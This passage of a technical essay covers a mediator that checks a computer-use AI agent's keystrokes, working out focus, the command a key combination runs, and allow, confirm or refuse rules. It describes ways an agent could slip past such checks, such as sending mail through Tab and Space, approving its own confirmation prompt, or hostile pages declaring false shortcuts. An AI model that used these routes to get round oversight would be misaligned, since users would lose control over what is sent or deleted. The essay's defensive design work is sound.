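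An answer that arrives on time can still be out of date. In a GNOME bug report from 2011, a test script checked a text editor's main text area whenever it received an event for the area gaining focus. Most of the time, the area wasn't yet marked as focused. One of the developers changed AT-SPI to set the mark before reporting the event, and called the change "a bit of a hack". These reports are old and can't show how often such failures happen now, but they are a reason to design a mediator to handle errors and contradictions. AT-SPI provides some warning through states for objects that are busy, that may be out of date or that no longer exist.

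### Known, partly known and unknown

A mediator can sort what it has found into three results, depending on how much it has established.

| Result | What the mediator has established | Example | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | the active window, the innermost focused element, and its text, selection, dialog and composition state | "Message body" in the active mail window | going on to work out what the key will do |
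| Partly known | the window or container, but not the element inside it or some other fact that matters for this key | a payment frame, or a canvas editor with an unreadable selection | only keys that would be acceptable whatever the missing fact turned out to be |
| Unknown | no reliable recipient, because a call failed or the answers conflict | the system reports a focused element in a window that isn't active | no keys until a new reading succeeds |

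The mediator can identify where keys will go even when the recipient is not a text field. If the mail window is active and no element in the page has focus, it can determine that a letter will go to the page as a whole, where it may trigger a shortcut. That fully identifies the recipient, even though typing the rest of the message there would be a bad idea.

Whether the target counts as partly known depends on the key. A mediator that can't read the selection can still judge the key that opens a new browser tab, but not Delete. With a remote desktop, the focused element could be anything on another computer, so very few keys would be acceptable in every case. It is usually best for the mediator to look further, for example by reading a frame separately or by querying the operating system as well as the page.

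If the mediator can't tell which element will receive the keys, it can repeat the query after a short pause or have the agent click into the intended field, then read everything again. It should not record a failed query as a "no". For instance, if it can't check whether an IME composition is in progress, it can largely rule one out by confirming that no IME is switched on, but the lack of an answer doesn't rule one out.

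Even a known result describes only the moment of reading, because the focus can move before the key arrives.

### A click that did not move the focus

ConnectOnion's *Focus Before Delete* (2026), an August post by a developer of agent software, describes a browser agent that skipped these questions. The agent was replacing the text in a LinkedIn profile editor open in a dialog. It clicked the editor, received a message that the click had succeeded, and then pressed select-all and Delete to clear the old text.

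Because the click had not moved the focus into the editor, select-all highlighted the page and Delete closed the dialog. All three actions returned success, so the agent received no sign that anything had gone wrong.

ConnectOnion doesn't explain why the click left the focus where it was, but this can happen in several ordinary ways. WHATWG notes that an element doesn't gain focus when a script calls its `click()` function. Some browsers also don't move the focus when a user clicks certain controls. In each case, a tool can correctly report that the click succeeded, and an agent that concludes from this that the editor now has focus will be wrong.

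ConnectOnion's tools already came with a recommendation to take a screenshot after typing. A screenshot would have shown a sentence typed into the wrong field, and the agent could then have moved it. But Delete had closed the editor, so a screenshot taken afterwards could only show that the editor was gone. An agent could work around this by typing harmless test text and taking a screenshot to see where it had landed before replacing it. This took two extra exchanges and an image to find out which element would receive the keys, which the browser could have reported at once.

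The developers added a query, `get_focused_element`, which returns the focused element's tag, role and label, a short preview of its value, and whether it is editable. It always hides passwords. It looks inside open shadow roots but not inside frames or closed shadow roots, which it treats as not safe to edit. The developers also changed the tool's key command to reject select-all, Backspace and Delete unless the focus is on something editable. To use one of these keys on the page as a whole, an agent has to set an explicit override in its request.

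Some tests checked that the tool recognised the dangerous keys, refused them, let ordinary keys through and obeyed the override. Others checked that the command line passed on the query's answer and the override correctly. The developers also used a real browser to test text areas, other editable elements, an open shadow root, a frame, an element detached from the page, and the original select-all failure. They report that 7,251 tests passed, but that figure covers all the project's tests that don't need a network, so it is little evidence of how thoroughly they tested this fix.

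All of this is a developer's own account of one incident, and nobody independent has confirmed it. It gives no figures for how often clicks fail to move the focus or how many legitimate keystrokes the new rule blocks. Related reports make the general problem believable. כהן's *The 3 isTrusted:false Bugs That Made LinkedIn Posts Impossible* describes a different tool that reported success while failing to post through a LinkedIn editor in a dialog, although the title points to a different cause, how the page treated events generated by a script. Chromium's *Focus the page before attempting to fill the form* changes some code so that it focuses the page before filling in a form, explaining that the typing tool won't work properly otherwise.

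### What the fix would and would not stop

The rule would prevent some of the worst accidents with mail programs. If the focus were on a list of messages, for example, ConnectOnion's tool would block both Ctrl+A and Delete because the list isn't editable.

The rule would not detect focus in the wrong text field. If the agent's click had left the focus in LinkedIn's search box, the rule would have let select-all and Delete clear the box. The agent could catch this by comparing the label that `get_focused_element` returns with the field it meant to edit, but the rule doesn't require this check. The hidden field of a canvas editor is also editable, so the rule would allow Delete there whatever the user had selected in the document.

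The rule can also be too strict, refusing to clear an ordinary text field inside a frame because the tool can't see into the frame. The agent then has to use the override. The override makes the agent's intention visible, but because the agent sets it itself, it doesn't stop an agent that is mistaken about where the focus is. A mediator could treat the override as a request for permission.

In the email example, the mediator can answer all six questions, and the focus is on an editable field, as the agent intended. ConnectOnion's check allows Ctrl+Enter, which isn't one of the three inputs it refuses. Adding Ctrl+Enter to the list wouldn't help, because the check refuses those inputs only when the focus is *not* editable. The mediator could therefore identify the field that would receive the keys and still let the agent send an email that the user wanted to keep as a draft.

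## Working out which command a key combination will run

In the email example, the mediator has determined that Ctrl+Enter will go to "Message body". It now needs a resolved command, which is a named command, such as "Send message", that it has established the keys will run. Developers normally declare a shortcut on the control it operates, so any record linking Ctrl+Enter to sending would be on the Send button or a menu item rather than on the focused field. The mediator therefore has to search the whole window for a control whose declared shortcut matches the keys.

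### Where developers declare shortcuts

Some declarations make a key work, while others only describe what separate code does.

| Declaration | What it contains | Who writes it | Does it make the key work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `aria-keyshortcuts` (web) | key combinations for an element | the page's author | no, a script has to |
| `accesskey` (web) | characters the author would like as a shortcut | the page's author, but the browser picks the combination | yes |
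| `enterkeyhint` (web) | a label for Enter on an on-screen keyboard, such as "send" | the page's author | no |
| input-method action (Android) | an action for the keyboard's action key, such as "send" | the app's developer | partly, because the app's code still has to do the sending |
| `AcceleratorKey` (Windows) | a shortcut that runs a command, such as Ctrl+S | the application's developer or interface toolkit | no |
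| `AccessKey` (Windows) | the keys that reach a menu or control, such as Alt+F | the application's developer or interface toolkit | no |
| menu item attributes (macOS) | a character and its modifier keys | the application's developer, or a user who has changed the shortcut | no, but they report the binding that the menu uses |
| key binding (AT-SPI on Linux) | a letter, a path through the menus and a shortcut | the application's developer or interface toolkit | no |

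To declare the shortcut in the email example, an author would put `aria-keyshortcuts="Control+Enter"` on the Send button. DigitalA11Y's *WAI-ARIA* describes the format as a space-separated list of shortcuts, each with any number of modifier keys and exactly one other key. The attribute does not change what the keys do. A 2016 draft of the standard, quoted by Schwerdtfeger in a message to a W3C mailing list, forbids browsers to change keyboard behaviour in response to the attribute and requires authors to handle the keys in a script.

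Because the declaration and the script are separate, an author can change one and forget the other. In an example from MDN, one line of code changes an element's declared shortcut from Alt+Shift+A to Alt+Shift+M but doesn't change which keys the page responds to. The attribute covers shortcuts that only move focus to an element as well as those that activate it. A mediator that finds the attribute on a Send button should assume that the keys press the button rather than only move focus to it.

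With `accesskey`, a web page's author requests one or more characters, and the browser chooses a key combination that activates the element or moves focus to it. In an example from W3C's *HTML5 Accesskey Bugs*, the requested characters for a "Compose" button are "N", "@" and "1". One browser might assign Command+N, another Alt+Shift+1, and a third nothing. A script can read the browser's choice from the `accessKeyLabel` property in browsers that support it. *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2025) proposed adding the property to Chrome. The effect of the key combination can also vary between browsers. In one of a set of *accesskey tests*, Internet Explorer, now retired, moved focus to a link instead of activating it.

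The third web attribute, `enterkeyhint`, changes the label on the Enter key of an on-screen keyboard. Its values include "search", "next" and "send", but a page can label the key "search" and still send a message when the user presses it. The attribute suggests what the page's author expects plain Enter to do, and it doesn't apply to Ctrl+Enter. Browsers normally leave it out of the accessibility tree, so a mediator would have to read it from the page's markup.

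When a user taps "send" on an Android on-screen keyboard, the keyboard passes an input-method action to the app. Android can handle the "next" action by moving the focus and "done" by closing the keyboard, but the app has to provide the code for sending. When a user presses Enter on a physical keyboard, Android can report the key press to the app without the "send" action. A simulated Enter key press may also reach the app without that action, so a mediator shouldn't assume that it has the same effect as tapping "send".

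On Windows, a developer can set the `AcceleratorKey` or `AccessKey` property without making the keys work, although some toolkits fill these properties in from the real binding. Browsers that follow W3C's mapping rules also use `AcceleratorKey` to expose a page's `aria-keyshortcuts`. The text in `AcceleratorKey` may therefore come from a program the user installed or from a web page the agent opened, and the mediator has to check which source it came from.

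A Mac's menus are a better source because macOS uses the same setting to display a menu item's shortcut and to match the keys. The accessibility attributes report that setting, so they normally change when a user assigns a different shortcut in System Settings. On Linux, AT-SPI can return a string such as "N;Alt+F:N;Ctrl+N" for a menu item called "New", which means that N works while the menu is open, Alt+F followed by N works from elsewhere, and Ctrl+N runs the command directly.

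### The lookup

The lookup starts with the keys and what the mediator has already found out about their recipient.

1. Normalise the keys by writing the combination and every declared shortcut in the same form.
2. Check system bindings. If the operating system or an assistive program will take the combination, return its command and stop.
3. Search the active application's menus and toolbars for enabled items with that combination, and add each match to a list of candidates.
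4. If the focus is in a web page, search the page for elements that declare the combination. Add each match and mark it as the page's own claim.
5. Add the focused element's default behaviour for that key, if it has one, such as adding a letter to a text field.
6. If there is one candidate and no other program or script is likely to act on the key first, return it as the resolved command. If there are several and the mediator can't establish which will run, return them all as a conflict. Otherwise return "unresolved".

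The condition in step 6 matters because scripts often handle keys without declaring them. The mediator can safely return the default behaviour for a letter in an ordinary text field, but it shouldn't return "new line" for Enter in a chat program's message box just because it found no other candidate.

The keys need normalising because the same modifier may appear as "Ctrl", "Control" or, in a German program's AT-SPI text, "Strg". On a Mac, a modifier value of 0 means Command alone and 1 adds Shift, so a mediator that read 0 as "no modifiers" would mistake Command+D for the letter D. Modifiers can be compared in any order, but keys in a sequence such as "g" then "a" must be compared in order.

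Keyboard layouts make this harder because `aria-keyshortcuts` refers to physical keys, not the characters they produce, as DigitalA11Y explains. A comment on WebKit's request to support the attribute gives the example of a French Mac keyboard, where users type 8 by holding Shift and pressing the "!" key. An author would therefore have to declare Command+8 as "Meta+Shift+!". The commenter adds that web pages had no way to detect a user's keyboard. A participant quoted in a message from Craig expects authors to supply "Alt F" on Windows and "Option F" on a Mac. A mediator running outside the page can get the current layout from the operating system, but it can't determine whether the author allowed for that layout.

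Steps 2 and 3 can also miss bindings. Windows has no call that lists every system-wide shortcut that other programs have registered, so the mediator's developer has to maintain part of that list. Many Windows applications add menu items to the accessibility tree only when a menu opens. The mediator could open each menu to read it, but that would move the focus it had just checked.

A dictionary of known shortcuts can fill some of these gaps. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, built one with about 400 entries to interpret recordings of people and agents using computers. Their system, MAP, combines the dictionary with the focused element and the state of the screen reader, so it can classify Shift+H as typing a capital letter in a text field or as moving to a heading when a screen reader is active.

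MAP's classification is too coarse for a mediator. It puts Ctrl+S, Ctrl+C and the function keys in one category for program commands, so it doesn't distinguish saving from sending. The paper reports 100% accuracy for this step, but only because fixed rules assign the categories. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues didn't compare those categories with human judgements. They did compare MAP's labels for what each action changed, which matched human labels for 87.3% of actions on average. A language model assigned those labels from recordings that included the surrounding actions, whereas a mediator has to predict the change before the agent presses anything. The figure also includes clicks, so it doesn't show how well the method works for shortcuts.

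### When two layers claim the same key

The lookup doesn't always follow the order in which programs receive the key. macOS normally passes a Command combination to elements in the active window before the menu bar, so one of those elements may act on keys that a menu item also lists. Many Windows applications instead check their own table of shortcuts before the focused control receives the key.

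Browsers reserve some key combinations and let pages override others. In an ordinary Chrome window on Windows, Ctrl+W closes the tab before the page can respond, but a page can act on Ctrl+S and stop the browser from opening its save dialog. If the agent presses Ctrl+S in an online editor, a mediator relying on the browser's menu would expect "Save page as", while the page's script might save the document or publish it. A match in the browser's menu is therefore reliable only for combinations that the browser reserves. Chrome normally reserves fewer of them in the window of an installed web app, so a list that is correct for one kind of window may be wrong for another.

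Pages can also conflict with assistive software. *A11yLTLNav* (2026), a study of accessibility failures that appear when people move around websites, describes an accessibility widget added to a page that takes keys the user's screen reader needs. In another example, a screen reader's context-menu command opens the browser's menu instead of the page's. In both cases, a mediator could find a real binding and still predict the wrong command.

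Two elements on a page may also request the same `accesskey`. According to W3Schools, Firefox activates the next element with that key, Chrome and Safari activate the last one, and Opera activates the first. If "Save" comes before "Send" in the page and both request "s", Chrome would send the message. A mediator that doesn't know the browser's rule should return both commands. Browser menus can cause conflicts too. WebAIM's *Keyboard Accessibility* recommends avoiding the attribute or using it with great care because browsers and assistive programs support it inconsistently.

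### Apple Mail and a webmail page

Suppose the user asks for a draft in Apple Mail, and the agent writes it and presses Shift+Command+D with the focus in the message body. The system doesn't reserve this combination, so the mediator searches Mail's menu bar. It may find an enabled item named "Send" with the character "D" and a modifier value of 1, which means Shift and Command. If nothing in the window handles the keys first, the combination resolves to "Send", and the mediator can hold the command for the user to confirm.

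The menu links the keystroke to a labelled control, which element-based mediation handles well. The mediator should read the menu while the message window is active, because applications can change their menu items when another window comes to the front. It also needs to recognise "Send" in the user's language. These are ordinary engineering problems that also apply to buttons.

On the webmail page, the agent presses Ctrl+Enter. The operating system doesn't reserve these keys, and the browser's menus don't list them. The mediator finds the Send button in the accessibility tree, but the button has no `aria-keyshortcuts` or `accesskey`. Multi-line text fields have no standard behaviour for Ctrl+Enter. The result is "unresolved", although a script on the page will send the email.

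The mediator could fall back on less formal evidence. Some pages put a shortcut in a button's tooltip or name, such as "Send (Ctrl-Enter)", and many companies publish lists of shortcuts. If the mediator recognises Gmail, it can look the keys up in Google's list, but that won't help with an unfamiliar mail service.

### Why a list of event listeners often doesn't help

A browser's debugging tools can list event listeners, the scripts that respond to events such as key presses. A mediator with access to these tools could look for a key listener on "Message body", then on each element that contains it. On a simple page, it might find a short function on the composing pane that checks for Ctrl and Enter and then calls `sendMessage`, which would be strong evidence that the combination sends the message.

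Many web applications instead attach one `keydown` listener to the whole page or to a container near the top of the document tree. The listener passes every key event it receives to other code, which may check a table of shortcuts, the user's settings and which part of the application is open. The mediator would find the same listener for the letter "e", Ctrl+B and Ctrl+Enter. It could determine that a script might handle these keys, but not which ones the script handles or what it does with them.

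Reading the listener's code may not show which command a key combination will run, because developers usually compress code before publishing it, and a program may build its table of shortcuts only while running. The mediator also cannot safely test the listener with a trial Ctrl+Enter, because many scripts would treat it as a real key press and send the email.

A list of listeners is more useful for ruling scripts out. If the field, its containers, the document and the browser window object have no listeners for keyboard or text-input events, the page's scripts are unlikely to change what the key does. The mediator can then rely more heavily on the element's default behaviour, though it still has to consider form submission and browser extensions. Large webmail applications probably do have such listeners.

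### How often web pages declare their shortcuts

Declarations are of limited use because few pages have them. *Accessibility*, a chapter in HTTP Archive's 2019 survey of the web, found `aria-keyshortcuts` on only 159 of more than 4 million sites. The older `accesskey` was more common, appearing on 2.47% of desktop pages and 1.74% of mobile pages.

Among sites that used shortcut keys, 13.03% of desktop sites and 15.56% of mobile sites had ambiguous declarations that gave the same shortcut to more than one element. HTTP Archive also found invalid values on 12.31% of pages that used any ARIA attributes, a group that includes `aria-keyshortcuts`. That figure isn't specific to shortcuts, but it is a reason to check that a declaration is valid before using it.

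These figures are seven years old, and usage may have grown since. HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025) gives no newer figure for either attribute, although *Accessibility 2025*, a planning document for the chapter, included a question about how common `accesskey` was. The survey also covers only public pages, so it can't show how often applications behind a login, such as mail, declare their shortcuts. Those applications are probably more likely to have shortcuts than an ordinary home page. The survey does show that a mediator shouldn't treat a missing declaration as evidence that a page has no shortcut.

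Even when a page's author supplies the attribute, it may not reach the accessibility tree. In *Support aria-keyshortcuts*, Jamie asked for Firefox to expose it, as Chrome already did, and the request was still open six years later. A mediator that can read the page's markup should therefore check for the attribute there too.

### Pressing the keys in a test copy

If nothing declares a shortcut, a developer can discover it by pressing the keys where no harm can result. For the webmail page, the developer can use a test account containing a draft addressed to another test account. A program records the state of the page, presses Ctrl+Enter and checks whether the draft closes and the message arrives. If so, it can add "Ctrl+Enter in the composing pane: Send" to a table that the mediator consults during the lookup.

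Accessibility researchers use similar methods to find pages that don't work with a keyboard. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026) cites three papers by Paul Chiou and colleagues, on keyboard failures in web applications, failures involving dialogs, and barriers to navigation. The tool in the first paper presses navigation keys such as Tab, Enter and the arrow keys, maps where each one leads, and compares the result with what a mouse user can operate. A mediator's developer could use a similar map to see which elements and dialogs the keys reach. The map wouldn't include an application's own key combinations unless the tool also pressed those.

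The order of events matters in these tests. *A11yLTLNav* represents an interaction as a series of actions and the interface states that follow them, because many failures don't show up in a single state. In one example, a user confirms a departure airport and the focus returns to the top of the page. The same problem arises when a tool looks for shortcuts, because an email may be sent several seconds after the key press and a command may change only what the next key does.

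Recent results suggest that automated testing would miss a lot. *Flow-A11y* (2026) tested a system that carries out set interactions on a page and collects evidence for particular accessibility requirements. The system detected 12 of 31 known failures, including 10 of the 23 that concerned keyboard use and focus. A general browser agent without the set interactions or rules for collecting evidence detected none. Operating the page was not enough without rules for what to record. These detection rates are for problems such as a confusing focus order, so they can't be read as success rates for discovering shortcuts, but a shortcut finder would face much the same problem of detecting what a key has changed.

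The number of tests also grows quickly. With four modifier keys, each either up or down, and 50 other keys, a tester would have 800 combinations to try in each state of the program. Testing every sequence of two combinations would take 640,000 trials per state. The test program would also have to restore the test account after each trial, because an earlier key could have changed the mode or deleted the draft. A developer would do better to start with the combinations that similar programs use for sending, deleting and paying.

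A positive result is more informative than a negative one. If Ctrl+Enter sends a message in the test account, it will probably do the same wherever the page version and settings match. If nothing happens, the shortcut may still work once the draft has a recipient, or for a user with different settings. The developer should store the version and settings with each result and repeat the tests when the page changes.

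### Why a page's declaration should only raise the assessed risk

A mediator may supervise an agent on a page whose author wants the agent to do something harmful. That author could attach `aria-keyshortcuts="Control+Enter"` to a button named "Save draft" while a script uses the same keys to send the message. The false declaration wouldn't interfere with the script because, as MDN's *aria keyshortcuts* notes, the attribute doesn't affect how the page works.

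The mediator should therefore let a declaration from an untrusted page raise its risk rating for a key combination, but never lower it. If *r* is the risk it would assign without the declaration and *d* is the risk of the declared command, the rating should be max(*r*, *d*). Suppose a mediator rates saving a draft at 1, an unresolved combination at 2 and sending an email at 3. If the page declares that Ctrl+Enter sends the email, the rating rises from 2 to 3 and the lookup can return "Send". If the page declares that it saves a draft, the rating stays at 2 and the combination remains unresolved.

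The rule is based on what happens when the mediator accepts a false claim about a key. If the claim is that the key sends an email, the user faces an unnecessary confirmation, but if the claim is that the key saves it, the email is sent without confirmation. The same reasoning applies when a page's declaration is out of date rather than deliberately false.

The rule wastes accurate information. If a page correctly declares Ctrl+B as the shortcut for its "Bold" button, the mediator may still treat the combination as unresolved. A hostile page could also declare every key dangerous, causing so many confirmation requests that the user might stop reading them. The organisation running the mediator can reduce the first problem by trusting particular sites, such as its own mail service, or by using results from a test copy. To reduce the second, the mediator could limit how many prompts one page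 can cause and stop the agent at that limit.

A harder objection is that the page's author also writes the names of its buttons. A mediator that lets an agent click "Cancel" already relies on the author's honesty, so it may seem inconsistent to distrust the same author's shortcuts. One difference is that people read and click visible buttons all day, and they would soon complain about a "Cancel" button that placed orders. Hardly anyone would notice a false `aria-keyshortcuts` value, because it doesn't appear on the screen or change what the keys do. But an author can also give a button a hidden name that differs from its visible text, and on a hostile page even the visible text may be false. The objection is therefore a good reason to be as cautious about button names on untrusted pages as about shortcuts, rather than to trust the shortcuts.

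## Deciding whether to allow, replace, confirm or refuse a keystroke

By this point the mediator has either resolved the keystroke to a command or failed to do so. It resolved the agent's Shift+Command+D in Apple Mail to "Send", but could not resolve its Ctrl+Enter on the webmail page. The mediator can now let the keys through, tell the agent to use a visible control instead, ask the user, or refuse. It needs a rule for choosing among these, and some rules don't require a resolved command.

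### Rules by application

The simplest rule is to decide once for each application whether the agent may use the keyboard there. Anthropic does this in its desktop app, which can let Claude control a user's own Mac or Windows computer. According to Anthropic's *Desktop application*, Claude can only look at browsers and trading platforms. In terminals and code editors, it can click and scroll, but not type or use keyboard shortcuts. In every other application that the user approves, it can click, drag, type and use shortcuts. Users can't change the level of control set for each type of application.

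This rule needs only the name of the active application, which is usually the easiest fact to establish. It stops Claude from typing `rm -r drafts` into a terminal through screen control. It also rules out the webmail example, because Claude can't press any keys in a browser it can only view. While Claude works, the app hides the user's other windows, so fewer windows can receive stray keystrokes.

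Mail programs, however, are in the group with full control. Claude could still send a message by pressing Ctrl+Enter in the desktop version of Outlook, Shift+Command+D in Apple Mail, or Enter in Slack's desktop app. File managers are also in this group. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which describes the command-line version, explains that users see the warning "Can read or write any file" before they approve Finder, the Mac's file manager. After they approve it, Claude can use the shortcut that deletes a file as freely as the one that opens a folder.

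The click-only level also leaves the agent some ways to run code. Clicking "Run" in a code editor can start a program, and clicking "Paste" in a terminal's menu may insert a command that the agent copied elsewhere. Users can list applications that Claude may never control, but Anthropic warns that Claude may still affect them indirectly through an allowed application. For instance, clicking a link in an approved mail program might open a page in a browser on the denied list.

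Anthropic also uses these levels to steer Claude towards dedicated tools. Claude can't type in a terminal window, but it can run shell commands through a separate Bash tool. Software can then check the full text of a command before running it, which is easier than working out what a series of keys will do in a window.

Rules that apply to a whole application suit programs in which most keys are dangerous or nearly all are harmless. They are less suited to a mail program, where an agent may type hundreds of harmless characters before pressing the shortcut that sends the message.

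### Rules by class of key

A mediator can instead sort keys into classes, such as characters, navigation keys, deletion keys and combinations with Ctrl or Command. It might allow characters in a field that accepts text, allow the arrow keys and Tab, and ask about everything else. ConnectOnion, for example, refuses select-all, Backspace and Delete outside editable elements. Rules based on key classes work in unfamiliar programs because they don't depend on a list of shortcuts.

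Rules based on classes of keys are also crude. Ctrl+B and Ctrl+Enter belong to the same class, so the mediator must either ask the user to confirm bold text or let the agent send the email without confirmation. The agent can also send the email with two keys that look harmless. Pressing Tab in "Message body" may move the focus to the Send button, and Space then presses it. Element-based mediation handles this case well if the mediator reads the focus again after the Tab. Space on a focused button normally has the same effect as a click, so the mediator can judge it by the button's name.

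Repeated keys need similar care when an agent requests them in one call. Pressing Delete ten times in a text field removes a few words, but in a message list each press may delete a message and select the next one. The mediator should therefore evaluate the whole series, or deliver the presses one at a time.

### Typed text

An agent's request to type text may contain other classes of key. Suppose the focus is on the recipient field of an email, and the agent asks to type an address, a tab, the word "Minutes" and a newline. The mediator should split this string at the tab and the newline and judge the four pieces in order:

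1. The address is ordinary text for the recipient field.
2. The tab is a Tab key press, which may move the focus to the subject field or accept a suggested recipient.
3. "Minutes" is text for whichever element now has focus, so the mediator has to read the focus again.
4. The newline is an Enter key press, which might move to the next field, submit a form or do nothing.

The mediator should also deliver the pieces separately, because only the first has a known recipient when the agent makes its request. If a tool has an option to press Enter after the text, the mediator can treat it as a newline at the end of the string. It should also treat a carriage return as a newline, because pressing Enter in a terminal normally sends that character.

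Splitting is unnecessary if the tool inserts the whole string into a multi-line field without simulating key presses. The newlines are then just part of the text, and asking the user about each one would be a nuisance.

In a terminal, the mediator should treat the text as a command. It needs to read the whole line, including anything already there, because an agent could type `rm -r` in one action and the folder's name in another. Tab makes this harder, since many shells use it to complete a partly typed file name. If the mediator approves `rm -r dr`, Tab and Enter together, it does so before the shell has filled in the name of the folder to delete. It should let the Tab through, read the completed line and only then decide about Enter. This approach fails if the terminal is running Vim, where the same characters are editing commands.

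### Rules by resolved command

If the lookup in the previous section resolves a keystroke to a command, the mediator can apply the same policy to keystrokes as to button clicks. For example, it might allow "Bold", ask for confirmation before "Send" and refuse "Delete permanently". This is the most precise rule when the lookup is correct. It also lets a user or company write a policy about effects without listing every program's shortcuts.

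Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits its browser extension from making purchases or permanent deletions, regardless of the permissions a user has granted. Even on a site where the user has allowed all actions, Claude must ask before downloading a file or entering potentially sensitive information. To apply the ban on permanent deletions to Shift+Delete in Outlook, a mediator would first have to recognize that the shortcut permanently deletes.

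Neither list includes sending a message, although Anthropic advises users to stay close and review Claude's work when it sends messages as them. So a user who wants only a draft would need a stricter rule.

The command's name may also not be enough to decide by, since "Send" could send a note to oneself or a message to the whole company. The mediator should therefore also consider the recipients for "Send" and the selection for "Delete".

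The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't cover unresolved keys. Allowing them lets the webmail message be sent, while refusing them all blocks many harmless shortcuts. A wrong resolution, such as mistaking a page's own Ctrl+S for the browser's save command, is worse because the mediator has no sign of the error.

### Replacing a shortcut with a visible control

When the agent presses Ctrl+Enter, the mediator can block the keystroke and tell the agent to use a visible control, so that the agent's next action shows what it was trying to do. If the agent meant to send the email, it will click "Send", and the mediator can stop that click because the user asked for a draft. If the agent wanted a new line, it can press Enter alone.

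This works for unresolved keys because the mediator doesn't have to know which control matches them. If it has resolved the command, it can make the replacement itself, for example by activating the "Send" item it found in Apple Mail's menu once the user has approved. It shouldn't try this with an unresolved combination, because if it guessed that Ctrl+Enter meant "Send" and clicked the button, it would cause the effect it was supposed to check.

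Replacing a keystroke takes an extra exchange with the agent, and sometimes there is no suitable control. A terminal has no button for most of what its keys do, and a canvas editor may draw buttons that don't appear in the accessibility tree. Clicking can also move the focus or clear a selection that the shortcut would have kept.

An agent may have trouble reaching an existing control. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often failed when it had to use a control deep in a submenu, such as a theme in PowerPoint's Design gallery. A mediator could allow harmless shortcuts for such controls and require a click only for unresolved keys.

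### Asking the user

A user can decide cases that the mediator can't, but only if the question is clear. "Allow Ctrl+Enter in 'Message body'?" is hard to answer without knowing the mail program's shortcuts. If the mediator has resolved the keys to a command, it can ask "Send this email to ana@example.com?" and show the message. If it hasn't, it should tell the user that the command is unknown and that many mail programs use Ctrl+Enter to send.

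Anthropic's advice to check before each step of a batch is especially important for keystrokes. If the application asks for approval of the whole batch at the start, it does so before any of the clicks, so nobody can be sure where the later keystrokes will go. Asking just before each consequential step lets the mediator report where the focus actually is.

A refusal should end the batch of calls, because text meant for a later step could otherwise be typed in the wrong place. Anthropic requires applications to run the calls in order and stop at the first failure. The application then returns an error for each remaining call, so that Claude has a record of which steps didn't run and can plan again. A mediator can handle a refused keystroke in the same way.

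Approving a plan in advance causes fewer interruptions. In the manual mode of Claude in Chrome, a user can approve a plan that lists the websites and the general approach. Claude then works within that plan and asks again before certain sensitive actions. But a plan to "write a reply in Gmail" probably won't mention Ctrl+Enter, so its approval gives the mediator little basis for deciding whether to allow those keys.

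Confirmation prompts also become less effective when they are frequent. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) argues that permission prompts seem unnecessary to people who already intend to grant access, so people learn to ignore them. Someone who has approved Ctrl+B nineteen times may not notice that the twentieth request is for Ctrl+Enter.

The agent must also not be able to answer the confirmation prompt itself. If a prompt opens on the same desktop with the focus on "Allow", the agent could approve its own action the next time it presses Enter. The mediator should hold all the agent's input until the user has answered, or show the prompt on another device. Anthropic's command-line version shows its prompts in a terminal window that it leaves out of Claude's screenshots. It also reserves Esc for stopping Claude, and intercepts the key so that malicious instructions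 can't use it to dismiss a dialog.

### Two hundred key actions under three rules

An invented example shows how these rules trade interruptions against mistakes. Suppose an agent drafting replies makes 200 key actions, and the user wants to approve every message before it goes out. The actions consist of:

- 150 text entries in a known field, with no tabs or newlines
- 30 navigation keys, all harmless
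- 12 combinations with a resolved command, of which 3 send a message
- 8 unresolved combinations, of which 2 send a message

A missed send is a message that goes out without a prompt.

| Rule | Prompts | Missed sends |
|---|---|---|
| By class: ask about everything except text and navigation | 20 | 0 |
| By command: ask about resolved sends and allow the rest | 3 | 2 |
| By command: ask about resolved sends and all unresolved keys | 11 | 0 |

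A mediator that checked only the focused text field would never prompt the user and would miss all five sends. The third rule prompts the user about 11 actions, compared with 20 under the class rule, so resolving commands saves nine prompts. That may justify the extra work for someone who uses an agent all day, but the saving depends on a reliable lookup. If the mediator wrongly resolves one of the three known sends to "Save draft", the second rule misses three sends and the third misses one, while the class rule still prompts the user about all five.

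Replacing keystrokes with clicks could reduce the prompts further. Suppose the agent can find visible controls for six of the eight unresolved combinations, including the two that send. The mediator would then prompt seven times, for the three resolved sends, the two clicks on "Send" and the two combinations that have no visible control. The agent would have to replan at least six actions.

All these counts hold only if the typed text is harmless. If two of the 150 entries ended with a newline in a chat program where Enter sends the message, each rule would miss two more messages unless the mediator split the text first.

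### What a ban on shortcuts would cost

A developer might ban key combinations altogether and make the agent use the mouse. The study by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues gives some idea of what the agent could lose. They recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing 60 everyday tasks on Windows, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. The table shows how often each group used a combination such as Ctrl+C, and how many tasks it completed.

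| | Key combinations per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people | 0.8 | 99.1% |
| Blind and low-vision people | 13.6 | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mouse and keyboard | 0.0 | 78.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, keyboard only | 7.0 | 41.7% |

When Claude had both a mouse and a keyboard, it never used a key combination, so banning key combinations would not have changed its results. This is encouraging for the ban, but the evidence is limited because the researchers had checked that every task was possible with a mouse, which excluded work that requires a shortcut. The model also dates from September 2025, and newer ones may use the keyboard differently. The count covers only combinations with a modifier key. Claude still made about 67 keyboard actions per task, including Tab and arrow keys, so a ban on all keys except those that type text could have hurt its results much more.

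The fall to 41.7% in the last row came from a condition that removed the mouse and left shortcuts available, so it doesn't measure the effect of banning shortcuts. The condition also told Claude to assist a blind user and raised the limit from 50 steps to 100. The result is better evidence that this model was poor at working by keyboard. After a dialog or overlay appeared, it often kept sending commands to the wrong application. A rule that prefers clicks would suit an agent with that weakness.

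The ban also has a drawback that completion rates don't measure. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues point out that blind and low-vision people can't easily observe or work alongside agents that point and click as sighted people do. An agent that worked by keyboard might be easier for them to follow, but a ban on shortcuts would remove much of that benefit. Whether or not it bans shortcuts, the mediator should apply its rules only to the agent's keystrokes, never to the user's.

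### Two older attempts to tie input to intent

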